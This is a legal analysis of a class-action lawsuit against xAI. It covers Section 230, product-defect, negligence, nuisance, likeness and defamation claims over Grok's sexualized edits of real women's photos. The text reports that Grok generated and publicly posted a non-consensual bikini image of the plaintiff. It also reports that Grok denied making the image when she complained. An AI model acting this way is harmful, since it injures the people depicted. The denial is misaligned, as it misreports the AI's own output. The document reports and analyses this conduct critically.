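Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 24 March 2026 to dismiss the case against Meta under Section 230. He accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced its wording without inspiration from the fraudsters, but concluded that the wording was "still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2026), suggests that on one reading the ruling leaves Section 230 little role when a model outputs something new, though the law would still apply when a model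 repeats existing material word for word.

Seeborg's reasoning goes against xAI's best argument. He treated Meta as a creator of the result even though the fraudsters began the process, chose the aim and described what they wanted, much as the stranger did with Doe's photo.

He dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, on the same day. Those plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had helped spread fraudulent advertisements, but not that Meta had helped make them. He held that Section 230 barred their claims because the fraudsters had created the content and Meta had provided neutral tools for distributing it. Doe's allegations are much closer to those in *Bouck*, since she says Grok generated the picture.

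*Bouck* does not bind Judge Pitts, and Seeborg had to assume that the allegations in it were true. xAI can also point out that Meta's tool allegedly wrote its own sales language, whereas Grok produced the bikini that the user requested. That difference is real but probably too small to save the defence, because no short request could specify the body that Grok generated.

Judges have reached similar results in recent cases about companies that build something out of other people's material. Ancestry, a genealogy company, allegedly put people's yearbook photos into promotional emails without their consent. It argued that it was only republishing pictures a school had published first. A judge in the same district rejected that argument in March because Ancestry had written the advertisements around the pictures, as Goldman recounted. Another court held that the data company LiveRamp was a content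 provider for dossiers it had assembled (Goldman, 2026, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*). These rulings should help Doe if xAI argues that her own photo was the source of the altered one.

By July, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, a firm that advises technology companies, saw courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when ruling on motions to dismiss (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

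The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June, when Seeborg dismissed their suit because their argument that Meta had made the false statements brought the case under a federal law that bars many state-law suits over securities. Roommates.com also eventually won, when the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate. Doe's case involves neither law. But if she gets past Section 230, she will have shown only that xAI can be sued over the picture. She will still have to prove every element of her claims.

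### Claims about how a service works

Even if a judge decides that the stranger alone provided the picture, Doe can argue that Section 230 does not bar a claim about Grok's design, because such a claim does not treat xAI as a publisher.

The Ninth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Parents sued after a young driver used a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed shortly before a fatal crash. They said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let the claim proceed because Snap could have fixed the alleged defect without changing anything its users posted. Product-defect law then determines whether such a claim succeeds.

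In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied *Lemmon* to X, in the case that Judge Forrest's three requirements come from. Two boys, unconnected to Jane Doe, said a trafficker had coerced them into making sexual images, which later appeared on Twitter. Twitter reviewed a report and found no violation. It removed the posts only when the Department of Homeland Security intervened, nine days after the first report. The court separated the claims by what each would have required Twitter to do.

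| Claim against Twitter | Did Section 230 bar it? | Nearest allegation about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Its tools made CSAM hard to report | No | Doe complained to Grok, which denied making the picture |
| It left reported posts up while it reviewed them | Yes | xAI did not design Grok to delete its own posts on request |
| Its search and hashtag features helped people find CSAM | Yes | None close, since Doe objects to the making and posting of the picture |
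| It did not promptly report known CSAM to the national clearinghouse | No | None in the January complaint |

The court reasoned that Twitter could improve its reporting form without monitoring or removing any particular post, even if better reporting led to more removals. Blocking a reported post is a decision about what to publish, and Section 230 protects such decisions when the content is someone else's.

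The ruling helps Doe less than it first appears to. Her allegation that Grok should be able to delete its own posts resembles the removal claim that failed. It avoids the same result only if the posts are xAI's own content, which depends on whether Grok or its user made the image.

The safeguards she wants raise a similar difficulty. xAI could remove sexual images from Grok's training data, or hire experts to test the system before release, without looking at anything a user posts. A filter on requests would have to check what users write, which xAI could call monitoring. An image classifier, which inspects a finished picture before Grok posts it, would monitor third-party content only if the picture counts as the user's content.

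Doe's injury also differs from the one in *Lemmon*. A driver using a speed filter can crash even if nobody ever sees the picture, but Doe was harmed by a picture that people saw. In *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, Goldman criticises the court for overlooking this feature of *Lemmon*. He also warns that any plaintiff can now claim that a service's reporting system was deficient. According to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025), Google and TikTok quickly argued in another case that the decision had not exempted every such claim from Section 230.

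The two boys asked the Supreme Court to review the parts of the case they had lost, with support from Florida and 16 other states. The Court refused on 18 May 2026, according to its docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp* (2026). The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in force, though it does not mean that the justices agreed with it. The two surviving claims can go ahead, and Judge Pitts has to follow the decision.

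The Ninth Circuit may narrow its reading of Section 230. In the spring, a panel used the law to reject a suit over Facebook's alleged role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, but all three judges indicated that earlier decisions had stretched it too far. Two of them wanted a larger panel to reconsider the court's reading, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026). A narrower reading would mainly help Doe with her complaints about posting and removal, because her argument that Grok created the picture already fits current law.

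## Whether Grok is a defective product

Even if Section 230 does not protect xAI, Doe still has to show that the company wronged her. Four of her eleven claims concern how xAI built and released Grok: design defect, manufacturing defect, negligence and public nuisance. No court has ruled on any of them in this case.

### What Doe would have to prove

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit has it. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan, usually in a single unit or batch. The maker is strictly liable for both, so Doe would not have to prove that xAI was careless. She would have to prove that Grok had a defect of one of these kinds and that it injured her.

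To prove negligence, Doe would have to show that xAI owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and that this caused her a kind of harm the law compensates.

California's rule on design defects comes from a lawsuit over a 1970 accident on a building site. Ray Barker was lifting timber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped out, and a falling piece of timber hit him. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or stabilising arms. Its maker blamed Barker's inexperience and the steep ground, and won after the trial judge told the jury that a defective design is one "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use".

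The California Supreme Court reversed that verdict. Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect:

1. **Consumer expectations.** The product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
2. **Risk against benefit.** The product's design caused the injury, and the maker cannot prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

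A product's design is defective if it fails either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, passing one test is not a defence under the other, so a product that meets consumers' expectations can still be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

The second test puts much of the burden of proof on the maker. Tobriner reasoned that the maker knows most about the cost and feasibility of alternatives. xAI likewise knows best what it trained Grok on, how it tested the system and what its filters blocked.

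Doe's lawyers allege that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous", although California courts stopped requiring plaintiffs to prove this in the 1970s. They also reverse the comparison of risks and benefits in one sentence of the complaint, where they write that Grok's risks are "significantly outweighed by any benefit" of its design. This is plainly a drafting error, since the rest of the claim argues the opposite, and they can correct it by amending the complaint.

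If the judge applied South Carolina law instead, Doe would lose both advantages. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010), the state's Supreme Court rejected the consumer-expectations test for design claims and required the plaintiff to prove that a feasible alternative design existed.

### Which test suits Grok

The consumer-expectations test fits Doe's case poorly. The person who used Grok on her photo apparently got what they asked for. xAI had also promoted Grok as having "a rebellious streak" and answering "spicy questions" that other systems reject, so its users had some reason to expect sexual material.

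Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are in a stronger position on this point. In one of those cases, *Raine*, the plaintiffs are suing over harm to someone who used the product himself. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal.

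Doe can answer that she was an ordinary user of X, and that ordinary users did not expect Grok to alter their posted photos to undress them. That is reasonable, since the feature had been open to everyone for little more than a week. But a jury would have to decide whose expectations count, a question the risk-benefit test avoids.

Under that test, a jury can consider how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what the product and its users would have lost with it. xAI will find it hard to dispute that the danger was likely, because the *New York Times* estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted during the surge were sexualized images of women.

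xAI would probably describe the benefit as photo editing in general, which many people enjoy. Doe's lawyers describe it as the ability to undress women. Neither description makes the right comparison, which is between Grok as xAI released it and the same editor with safeguards. Users of the safer version would lose some harmless edits, such as swimwear pictures of themselves or jokes among friends. That is a small loss beside the harm Doe describes.

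xAI's own conduct suggests that a safer design was feasible. Within two weeks of Doe's complaint to Grok, X announced that @grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Doe could not freely use this against the company, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from proving a defect or negligence by pointing to later improvements. The rule does allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes it. xAI may therefore prefer not to dispute it.

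### Why the manufacturing claim fits badly

A court can usually recognise a manufacturing defect by comparing the broken item with the manufacturer's design or with other units of the same product. One of Tobriner's examples was the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation.

Doe's lawyers make no such comparison. They allege that Grok is defective because it creates and publishes revealing deepfakes, and elsewhere they say that xAI "specifically designed" it to make "spicy" content. Oregon and Virginia similarly allege that xAI built "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If those allegations are right, Grok matches the design xAI intended.

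The alternative claim could still become useful if xAI says it never meant Grok to make these pictures, because Doe's lawyers could use that denial to support it. The @grok account posted about "lapses in safeguards" on or before 3 January. If xAI had designed a working filter and then released a version with the filter switched off by mistake, the product would have differed from what the company intended. Doe's lawyers would still need evidence of a particular failure. A filter that worked as written but was too weak would be a design problem, because every copy of the software would share it.

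### The four alleged defects

The complaint identifies four flaws in Grok's design. They overlap, but each points to a different remedy.

Doe's lawyers say Grok lacks a safeguard to ensure that it puts people in sexualized or revealing images only with their consent. Software can't determine from a photograph whether someone consented, and a user can lie about it. As a rough check, xAI could have allowed revealing edits only when the photo came from the account making the request. That would have stopped a stranger from using Doe's post directly, but not from saving her photo and uploading it again. A flat ban on revealing edits of real people would be simpler, and X later announced one for @grok.

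The broadest allegation is that Grok has a process that creates the pictures. It adds little to the allegation about consent, since the remedy is again for Grok to refuse to make them. It is also the easiest for xAI to attack as a complaint about what an image shows rather than how a product works.

One alleged defect is that Grok published the edited photos, as public replies under the original posts. xAI could have sent them privately to the person who asked, as ordinary editing apps do. More than a hundred people might then never have seen Doe's picture. The stranger would still have had it and could have posted it, but only separately, under their own name or username. This alleged defect is the most specific to Grok, and fixing it doesn't require software to judge whether a picture is sexual. It would not help South Carolina Roe, because the images of her never appeared on X.

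**Doe complained to Grok, but it had no working way to remove its own post.** A deletion tool would have shortened the three days that the picture stayed up, but it would not have prevented the picture or the shock of finding it. xAI might object that people would falsely claim to be in pictures they wanted gone. Such abuse would do little harm, because someone can usually make the edited image again. Section 230 is the greater threat to this allegation, for the reasons given in the previous section.

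### The five safeguards

Doe's lawyers contend that Grok lacked safeguards that are standard among image generators. They name OpenAI and Google as xAI's main competitors, but their support for the claim about industry standards is uneven.

| Safeguard | What the complaint alleges about xAI | What it cites for other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Did not use standard filtering methods | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o and Google's model card for Imagen 4 |
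| Adversarial testing before release | Did not test appropriately | No document; it refers to "many AI companies" |
| Screening requests | Did not properly screen requests to Grok on X | Google's developer documentation for Imagen |
| System instructions | Set no restriction on adult sexual content and no rule against deepfakes of women | Unnamed reports about OpenAI's and Google's private instructions |
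| Checking images before display | Used no image classifier, or used one ineffectively | No document |

System cards and model cards are companies' own descriptions of their models, so they can show what safety measures OpenAI and Google say they take but are weaker evidence of how well those measures work. The lawyers have so far offered no document to support their claims about testing and image checks. They don't need one to file a complaint, but they would need evidence of what was standard to persuade a jury.

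The plaintiffs could also win without proving an industry standard. Under California's risk-benefit test, one competitor's working filter helps show that a filter was feasible. In Barker's case, the evidence showed that a competitor offered stabilising arms as an optional extra, although on a taller machine.

**Filtering training data** means removing sexual and abusive images before a model is trained. A model trained on few images of naked bodies is less likely to draw a convincing one. This is only a partial solution. The altered picture of Doe put her in a bikini, and swimwear appears in many ordinary holiday photos and shop catalogues. A company that removed all of those would also stop its model from drawing a normal beach scene.

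**Adversarial testing**, or "red teaming", means hiring outside experts to try to get round a system's safeguards before the public can use it. It finds weaknesses but does not fix them. This case may not have required it, since AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked. An employee could have discovered the problem by trying a few such requests before launch. If xAI did run such tests and released the feature anyway, the results would help Doe more than a lack of testing would.

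**Screening requests** means checking the user's words before Grok generates anything. Even a crude screen should catch many direct requests, but it can miss those that are misspelled, indirectly worded or in another language. Whether a request is harmful may also depend on the photo. A request for swimwear, for example, is harmless if the photo shows a shop mannequin. Doe's lawyers don't quote the request for her picture, so we can't tell how easily a screen would have stopped it.

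**System instructions** are the system prompts described in the previous section. The complaint cites the one about adult content and a published safety prompt that instructed Grok not to create or distribute CSAM, even in fictional depictions. According to the lawyers, the safety prompt contained nothing similar about deepfakes of adult women. xAI could easily have added a sentence about them. But language models don't follow instructions perfectly, and users often find wording that gets around them.

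**Checking images before display** means running each finished picture through an image classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories. This works however the user phrased the request. The studies of Grok suggest that it was practical. The *New York Times*, for instance, used AI models to sort 525,000 of Grok's images, and a company that generates the images should be able to do at least as much. A classifier can't detect whether the person pictured agreed to the edit, and it sometimes mislabels images. xAI could reduce the consent problem by comparing the original photo with the result and blocking edits that remove clothing from a real person.

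Screening requests and checking images look like the most useful of the five measures for Doe's own picture, because either could have stopped that post before anyone saw it.

### Whether any one safeguard would have stopped every image

Doe's lawyers write of each safeguard except system instructions that, if xAI had used it, "the deepfakes would never have been created and posted to X".

That claim can't be right as stated. Testing doesn't prevent anything unless someone acts on the results. The lawyers themselves write only that filtering training data "reduces" a model's tendency to make sexual images. They also call image classifiers "a last line of defense", which implies that the earlier defences let some images through.

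After xAI tightened Grok's limits in January, @grok posted far fewer revealing pictures but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This suggests that earlier safeguards would have prevented most of the revealing pictures, but not all.

To win her own case, Doe needs to show that a reasonable safeguard would probably have stopped the one picture of her, which doesn't require the stronger claim. That picture, a revealing bikini edit of a real woman's photo, is the kind these safeguards are meant to catch. The exaggeration matters more for the class, because if safeguards would have stopped only nine pictures in ten, xAI can argue that some class members would have suffered the same harm anyway, and that nobody knows which ones.

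### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and the usual examples are cars, chairs and water heaters. Software companies have long argued that they provide a service. Lawyers at the firm Hollingsworth, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the view that software is not a product as the prevailing theory. Courts have also generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, even when the item that contains them is a product.

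The best-known ruling that applies product law to a chatbot is *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. The company moved to dismiss her product claims, arguing that the app is a service.

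Judge Anne Conway distinguished allegations about what the characters said to the boy, including sexual remarks, from allegations about how the company built the app. The design allegations were that the app didn't verify users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and had no reporting mechanism or way to exclude indecent content. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. She let the design claims continue because, in her view, the design had made the harmful conversations possible.

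xAI could use the same distinction against Doe. She was hurt by an image, and images are on Conway's list of things that courts generally don't treat as products. Doe's reply is that she objects to choices xAI made before anyone typed a request, such as releasing an editor without an image check and having it answer in public. Her complaint about public posting fits *Garcia* best, because xAI could have changed where Grok sent its pictures without changing what any of them showed.

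This argument is also in tension with her answer to Section 230, where she stresses that xAI itself created the picture. Here she has to focus on the system that produced it. She can consistently argue both, since a company can be responsible for a system and for its output, but her lawyers will have to word each argument carefully.

Conway's ruling is limited because she was applying Florida law and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025, she refused to clear the way for an early appeal, according to a case citation in the National Law Review. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope.

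Courts in California have disagreed about whether similar technology is a product. Conway contrasted two rulings from 2023. A state trial judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but left open whether features such as its recommendation algorithm might be products. In the Northern District of California, where Doe is suing, a federal judge examined social media platforms one function at a time and found that some alleged defects could support product claims. That approach suits Doe, who alleges four defects in separate functions of Grok.

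In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. The court in that case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, refused to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, and the plaintiffs won on negligence alone. If Judge Pitts takes the same view, Doe's negligence claim may survive even if her product liability claim fails. But a chatbot that generates pictures differs from a platform that connects people, so the refusal may not apply to Grok.

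Chatbot cases multiplied in 2026, but some of the decisions settled only where and when cases would proceed. In February a California judge grouped at least nine suits against OpenAI in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title is only a label and doesn't mean the court considers ChatGPT a product. In April Judge Seeborg let a federal suit over two deaths continue alongside a state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was deciding whether the two cases overlapped too much, not whether ChatGPT was defective.

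The arguments on the merits continue. In May Google told the federal court in San Jose that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described relatives in a San Francisco courtroom who did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

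A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, adds the objections that many things besides a chatbot influence a suicide and that the First Amendment may protect chatbot output. The first has little force here, because Grok made the picture itself and no later decision by Doe contributed to it. The free-speech objection is more serious. Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the app's output was speech, so xAI can still argue that Grok's pictures are speech.

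Oregon argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). This argument may avoid the dispute over whether Grok is a defective product.

### Whether the user's misuse excuses xAI

xAI blames users who break its terms of service. Under California's design tests, that is a defence only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. The maker of Barker's loader also blamed the way he had used it, and one of the trial judge's errors was to limit the jury to the machine's "intended use".

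The use of Grok on Doe's photo was easy to foresee, because people had been using the @grok account to make sexual deepfakes since the summer of 2025. xAI's terms may even hurt its defense, since they forbid the practice, which suggests the company had thought of it.

OpenAI is making a stronger version of the argument in Florida, where a woman has sued it over a mass shooting at a university. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman also went on to commit a crime in the physical world after using ChatGPT. In Doe's case, the stranger told Grok what to make, and Grok made and posted it, so the stranger needed no secret plan or further act.

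Misuse may still reduce what xAI has to pay. Under California's Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, a defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for harm such as distress. A jury could assign part of the fault to the stranger even though Doe hasn't sued that person. Most of her alleged harm is distress, so the reduction could be large.

### Negligence and what xAI knew

Unlike in a negligence claim, the jury in a design claim judges the product rather than the company's behaviour. Tobriner noted that a company that took reasonable precautions may not be negligent but may still be strictly liable if its product turns out to be unsafe. What xAI knew, and when, therefore matters most to Doe's third claim.

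The complaint cites a June 2023 finding by NBC News of sexual deepfakes of popular TikTok users on X, including a clip with more than 21 million views. It also cites a July 2025 exchange, less than two weeks before xAI launched Grok Imagine, in which a senior employee wrote publicly that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. When someone mocked the idea that xAI worked on safety, the employee answered, "working on it". The exchange suggests that xAI knew it was short of safety staff, but it also shows that the company was trying to hire more. Hendrix mentions a CNN report that important safety employees had left xAI.

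Timing could make some plaintiffs' claims stronger than others. Grok altered New Jersey Doe's photo on 4 or 5 January, after the public outcry had begun and the @grok account had posted that a fix was urgent. xAI would find it harder to claim it was caught by surprise in his case than in Ohio Doe's, where the events began on 1 January.

*Garcia* gives Doe a useful model for arguing duty. Conway found that the company had plausibly created a foreseeable risk by releasing its app and could control that risk. The same reasoning could apply to Grok, but Doe must persuade a court to apply it under California law.

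### Distress without physical injury

Doe did not use Grok, but that alone should not defeat her product claims. Tobriner wrote of designs that are unsafe to "consumers, users, or bystanders", and Florida's courts likewise protect bystanders whose injuries a maker could foresee. For example, a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can sue over the brakes.

Doe's type of injury is a much bigger problem. Courts developed strict liability for products that physically injure people or damage their property. Doe alleges lost time, distress, harassment, loss of privacy and damage to her reputation, but no physical injury or illness. The lawsuits over chatbot deaths don't help her here, because death is a physical harm.

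Negligence has a similar limit. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire and Rubber Co.* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that people have no general duty to avoid carelessly causing others distress. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant breached some other duty to her and, with rare exceptions, that the breach threatened her with physical injury. A picture on a social network does not obviously threaten physical injury. Doe's five unpaid hours are a real financial loss, but not a physical injury.

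Doe has a reasonable reply in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), where the same court let a man sue for distress alone after a doctor wrongly diagnosed his wife with syphilis and told her to inform him. The court treated him as a direct victim of the mistake. Doe can argue that she is a direct victim too, since Grok altered her own photograph and distress is the most predictable result of such an edit. But later courts have read *Molien* narrowly and look for an existing duty or relationship between the parties. She would have to convince Judge Pitts that releasing a photo editor creates a duty to everyone whose photo it might alter.

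This objection is a greater threat to her first three claims than the argument that software is not a product. Courts have begun to accept product claims against apps, but those cases mostly involve death or illness. Her privacy and defamation claims don't have this weakness, because the law has long compensated distress and damaged reputations in such cases without requiring a physical injury.

### Public nuisance

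A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Traditional examples include blocking a highway and polluting a river. Governments bring most of these cases. Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to her, which courts have traditionally taken to mean that her harm must differ in kind, not just in amount, from everyone else's. For example, a driver can sue if she crashes into an obstruction on the highway, but not if it only delays her.

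Doe's lawyers argue that Grok put everyone at risk of having a photo altered, but that she and the class actually appeared in altered photos. That is a fair account of special injury, because being at risk of harm differs from suffering it. Her injury can be special even if many people share it, as long as the general public doesn't.

The requirement of a public right is harder to meet. The lawyers claim that the public has a right to be free of sexual deepfakes made without consent, which they derive from rights to peace, privacy, comfort, health and safety. They take their definition of nuisance from section 821B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. But the official commentary on that section counts against them, because it says that a public right is collective, unlike an individual's right not to be assaulted, defamed or negligently injured.

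The wrong that Doe describes is much more like defamation than like a blocked road. Each person has a right not to appear in such a picture, and Grok violated that right separately for each victim, however many there were. Doe could instead point to an effect on the public as a whole, for example that women stopped posting photos on X because they feared what Grok would do with them. The complaint comes close by alleging that the practice normalises image-based abuse, but it cites no evidence that people withdrew from public life online. Without that evidence, public nuisance is probably the second-weakest of the four claims, after manufacturing defect.

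## Likeness, reputation, privacy and distress

Six of Doe's claims allege wrongs to her personally. Two concern her likeness, two her privacy, one her reputation and one her distress. None requires a physical injury or a defective product. But judges and lawmakers developed these claims with advertisers, newspapers and people who pry in mind, whereas xAI's software apparently altered and posted her photo without anyone at the company looking at it. No court has ruled on any of the six in her case.

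Lawyers suing over Grok's images have chosen different combinations of these claims. The plaintiff in a New York suit alleges defamation, misappropriation of likeness and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk's xAI sued again* (2026). Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued in Doe's district in November over images that Grok allegedly posted beneath her photo in the same week. She claims emotional distress, but not defamation, intrusion or misuse of her likeness, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi, 2026) cites a 2019 article by Douglas Harris, who argued that several of these doctrines cannot handle deepfakes of people who aren't famous.

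### Two ways to claim a likeness

Doe's fifth claim, appropriation, comes from judge-made law. California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1803. Appropriation of Name or Likeness* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), requires her to prove that xAI used her likeness without her consent, gained "a commercial benefit [or some other advantage]" from it, and harmed her by doing so.

Only the requirement that the defendant benefited is likely to be hard to meet. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* describes this as an advantage gained "commercially or otherwise", so the attention that Grok's pictures attracted might be enough. Doe's lawyers describe the claim more narrowly than they need to, as one about "commercial gain".

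Her sixth claim is harder to prove. It rests on *Civil Code section 3344*, which applies to anyone who "knowingly uses" another person's likeness on or in products, or to advertise or sell something. The jury instruction for this statute, CACI's *1804A. Use of Name or Likeness* (2008), also requires the use to be "directly connected" to the defendant's commercial purpose. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, adds that the person must be "readily identifiable" in a photograph. Doe should easily meet that requirement, because Grok's picture appeared in the thread under her own post.

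If Doe proves all this, she can collect the $750 minimum without showing a financial loss, plus any profits xAI made from using her likeness. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a California appeals court explained that lawmakers set the minimum to help ordinary people, whose names have no market value. It allowed only one minimum payment to a man whose name appeared on more than 14,000 certificates of authenticity, so Ohio Doe would probably not collect $750 for each of her six images.

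The statute also carries a risk. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, and that includes a plaintiff who loses.

### The "free trial" theory

Doe's lawyers have to connect a picture from 3 January with a sale. They argue in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* that the free period before the January paywall "acted as" a free trial, which companies use to entice customers to buy later.

The dates don't fit this theory well. X took down Doe's picture on the third day, before the paywall existed, so nobody could have gone straight from her post to the new offer. The words "acted as" also describe an effect, while the statute concerns purpose. The lawyers don't allege that xAI had decided by 3 January to start charging. The theory would be much stronger if internal messages showed that xAI planned to attract users with free edits and then bill them.

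A better argument, which doesn't depend on the paywall, is that each picture @grok posted was a public sample of something people could pay to use more. According to the complaint, xAI was already selling access to Grok through X Premium at $8 a month and through its own app at $30 or $300 a month. Free users of X could make only a limited number of images a day.

xAI can reply that a picture of a cat would have advertised Grok just as well, and that a daily limit makes no use of anyone's face. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a country rapper complained that Facebook ran advertisements beside pages other people had made about him. A California appeals court held that Facebook had not used his identity. Doe has a fair answer, because Facebook had only hosted those pages, whereas Grok itself made and posted the picture of her.

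The closest ruling on AI-altered images is the Ninth Circuit's *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2024). Young, a reality-television contestant, sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets users swap their faces with celebrities' faces in film and television clips. The free version stamped each result "made with reface app", which users could remove only by subscribing. Young called the free images "teasers" for the paid version, according to the trial judge's account of his complaint on FindLaw. The appeals court let his claim continue, but its decision does not bind Judge Pitts.

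| | Young's allegations about Reface | Doe's allegations about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears | A television personality already in the app's library | An X user whose photo a stranger chose |
| Mark on the free image | "made with reface app" | None, although the @grok account posted it |
| What a subscription added | Removal of the mark | More images a day and, from 8 January, any images through @grok |
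| How the company knew who it was using | Users could search the library by name | No comparable list |

In Young's case, the watermark made a clip work as an advertisement. Doe's lawyers stress that her picture had no such mark, because that helps them argue that viewers took it for a real photo. They could argue that the account name @grok served the same purpose as the watermark. But the more clearly that name advertised Grok, the more likely viewers were to realize that software had made the picture. This makes it hard for Doe to make the strongest case for both her likeness claims and her defamation claim.

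The word "knowingly" is another obstacle. The Ninth Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the statute requires a company to know it is using a particular person's likeness. Young could meet that standard because the app's library was searchable by name, but nobody at xAI picked Doe. If the statute requires such knowledge, her claim under it probably fails, unless her complaints to Grok and X count as telling xAI about her.

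Other cases about free samples differ in a way that hurts Doe. In *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc* (2022), also from the Northern District of California, people sued a company for using free "teaser profiles" of them to promote memberships. A customer who buys a membership may well want to know more about the person in the profile, but hardly anyone would subscribe to Grok to see more of Doe in particular. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has also opposed a broad reading of the statute, warning the Ninth Circuit in a 2024 brief in *Nolen v. PeopleConnect, Inc* that it would threaten banner advertising.

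Doe could instead argue that xAI used her likeness "on or in" a product, an argument that doesn't depend on an advertisement. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court applied nearly identical words to an artist who sold T-shirts with his drawing of the Three Stooges. A picture that Grok makes for a subscriber looks like such a product. Doe's lawyers don't say whether the stranger was a paying user, but xAI's records should show it. If the stranger was paying, her picture was part of a paid service, which would help her more than the free-trial theory.

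xAI could respond with copyright law. The Ninth Circuit has held that it can override a likeness claim when a company distributes the picture itself rather than using it to advertise something else.

xAI might also defend the picture as free expression. Under CACI's *1805. Affirmative Defense to Use or Appropriation of Name or Likeness* (2003), it would have to prove either that the picture gave Doe's likeness a new expression, meaning or message, or that the picture's value did not come mainly from her fame. Because she isn't famous, xAI seems able to prove the second almost automatically. A court should be reluctant to read the instruction that way, because it would give ordinary people less protection than celebrities under a statute that lawmakers passed partly to benefit ordinary people. The defence is also weak for advertisements, so it matters most if Doe relies on the product theory.

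### Whether the picture stated a fact

Defamation requires a false statement of fact that tends to injure someone's reputation. California's Civil Code expressly includes a "picture" in its definition of libel, so xAI can't defeat the claim just by showing that Grok wrote nothing false about Doe.

Courts have accepted that a doctored photo can give the kind of false impression Doe's lawyers describe, that she willingly posed for it. In *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004), a sheriff's deputy altered a photo of a colleague so that she seemed to be exposing her breasts, then emailed it to others. The Iowa Supreme Court treated the image as libel. Doe's case is more difficult because the picture in *Kiesau* gave no clue that it was fake.

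Anyone who read the thread on X could see Doe's original photo, the stranger's request and the result, posted from the @grok account. Courts consider such context. In *Knievel v. ESPN* (2005), a caption on a website called the stuntman Evel Knievel a pimp. The Ninth Circuit considered the joking captions elsewhere on the site and decided that readers would not take this one literally. Many regular users of X in the first week of January would likewise have known that a picture from @grok was AI-generated.

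The missing label matters more outside the thread. Someone who received a saved copy or opened the image at its direct web address would see only a realistic photo of Doe. An acquaintance who rarely used X might also misunderstand the original post, since a newcomer couldn't tell from the name "Grok" that a picture is false.

Doe's lawyers write that "one or more persons" understood the picture in a damaging way, but they have not yet identified anyone who was fooled by it. Doe told acquaintances that the photo was not real, which shows that she feared they would believe it, not that they did. Testimony from one co-worker who took the picture for a real photo would help her more than the absence of a label. Even without such testimony, a judge ruling on an early motion to dismiss may well decide that viewers could have understood the post either way and let the claim continue.

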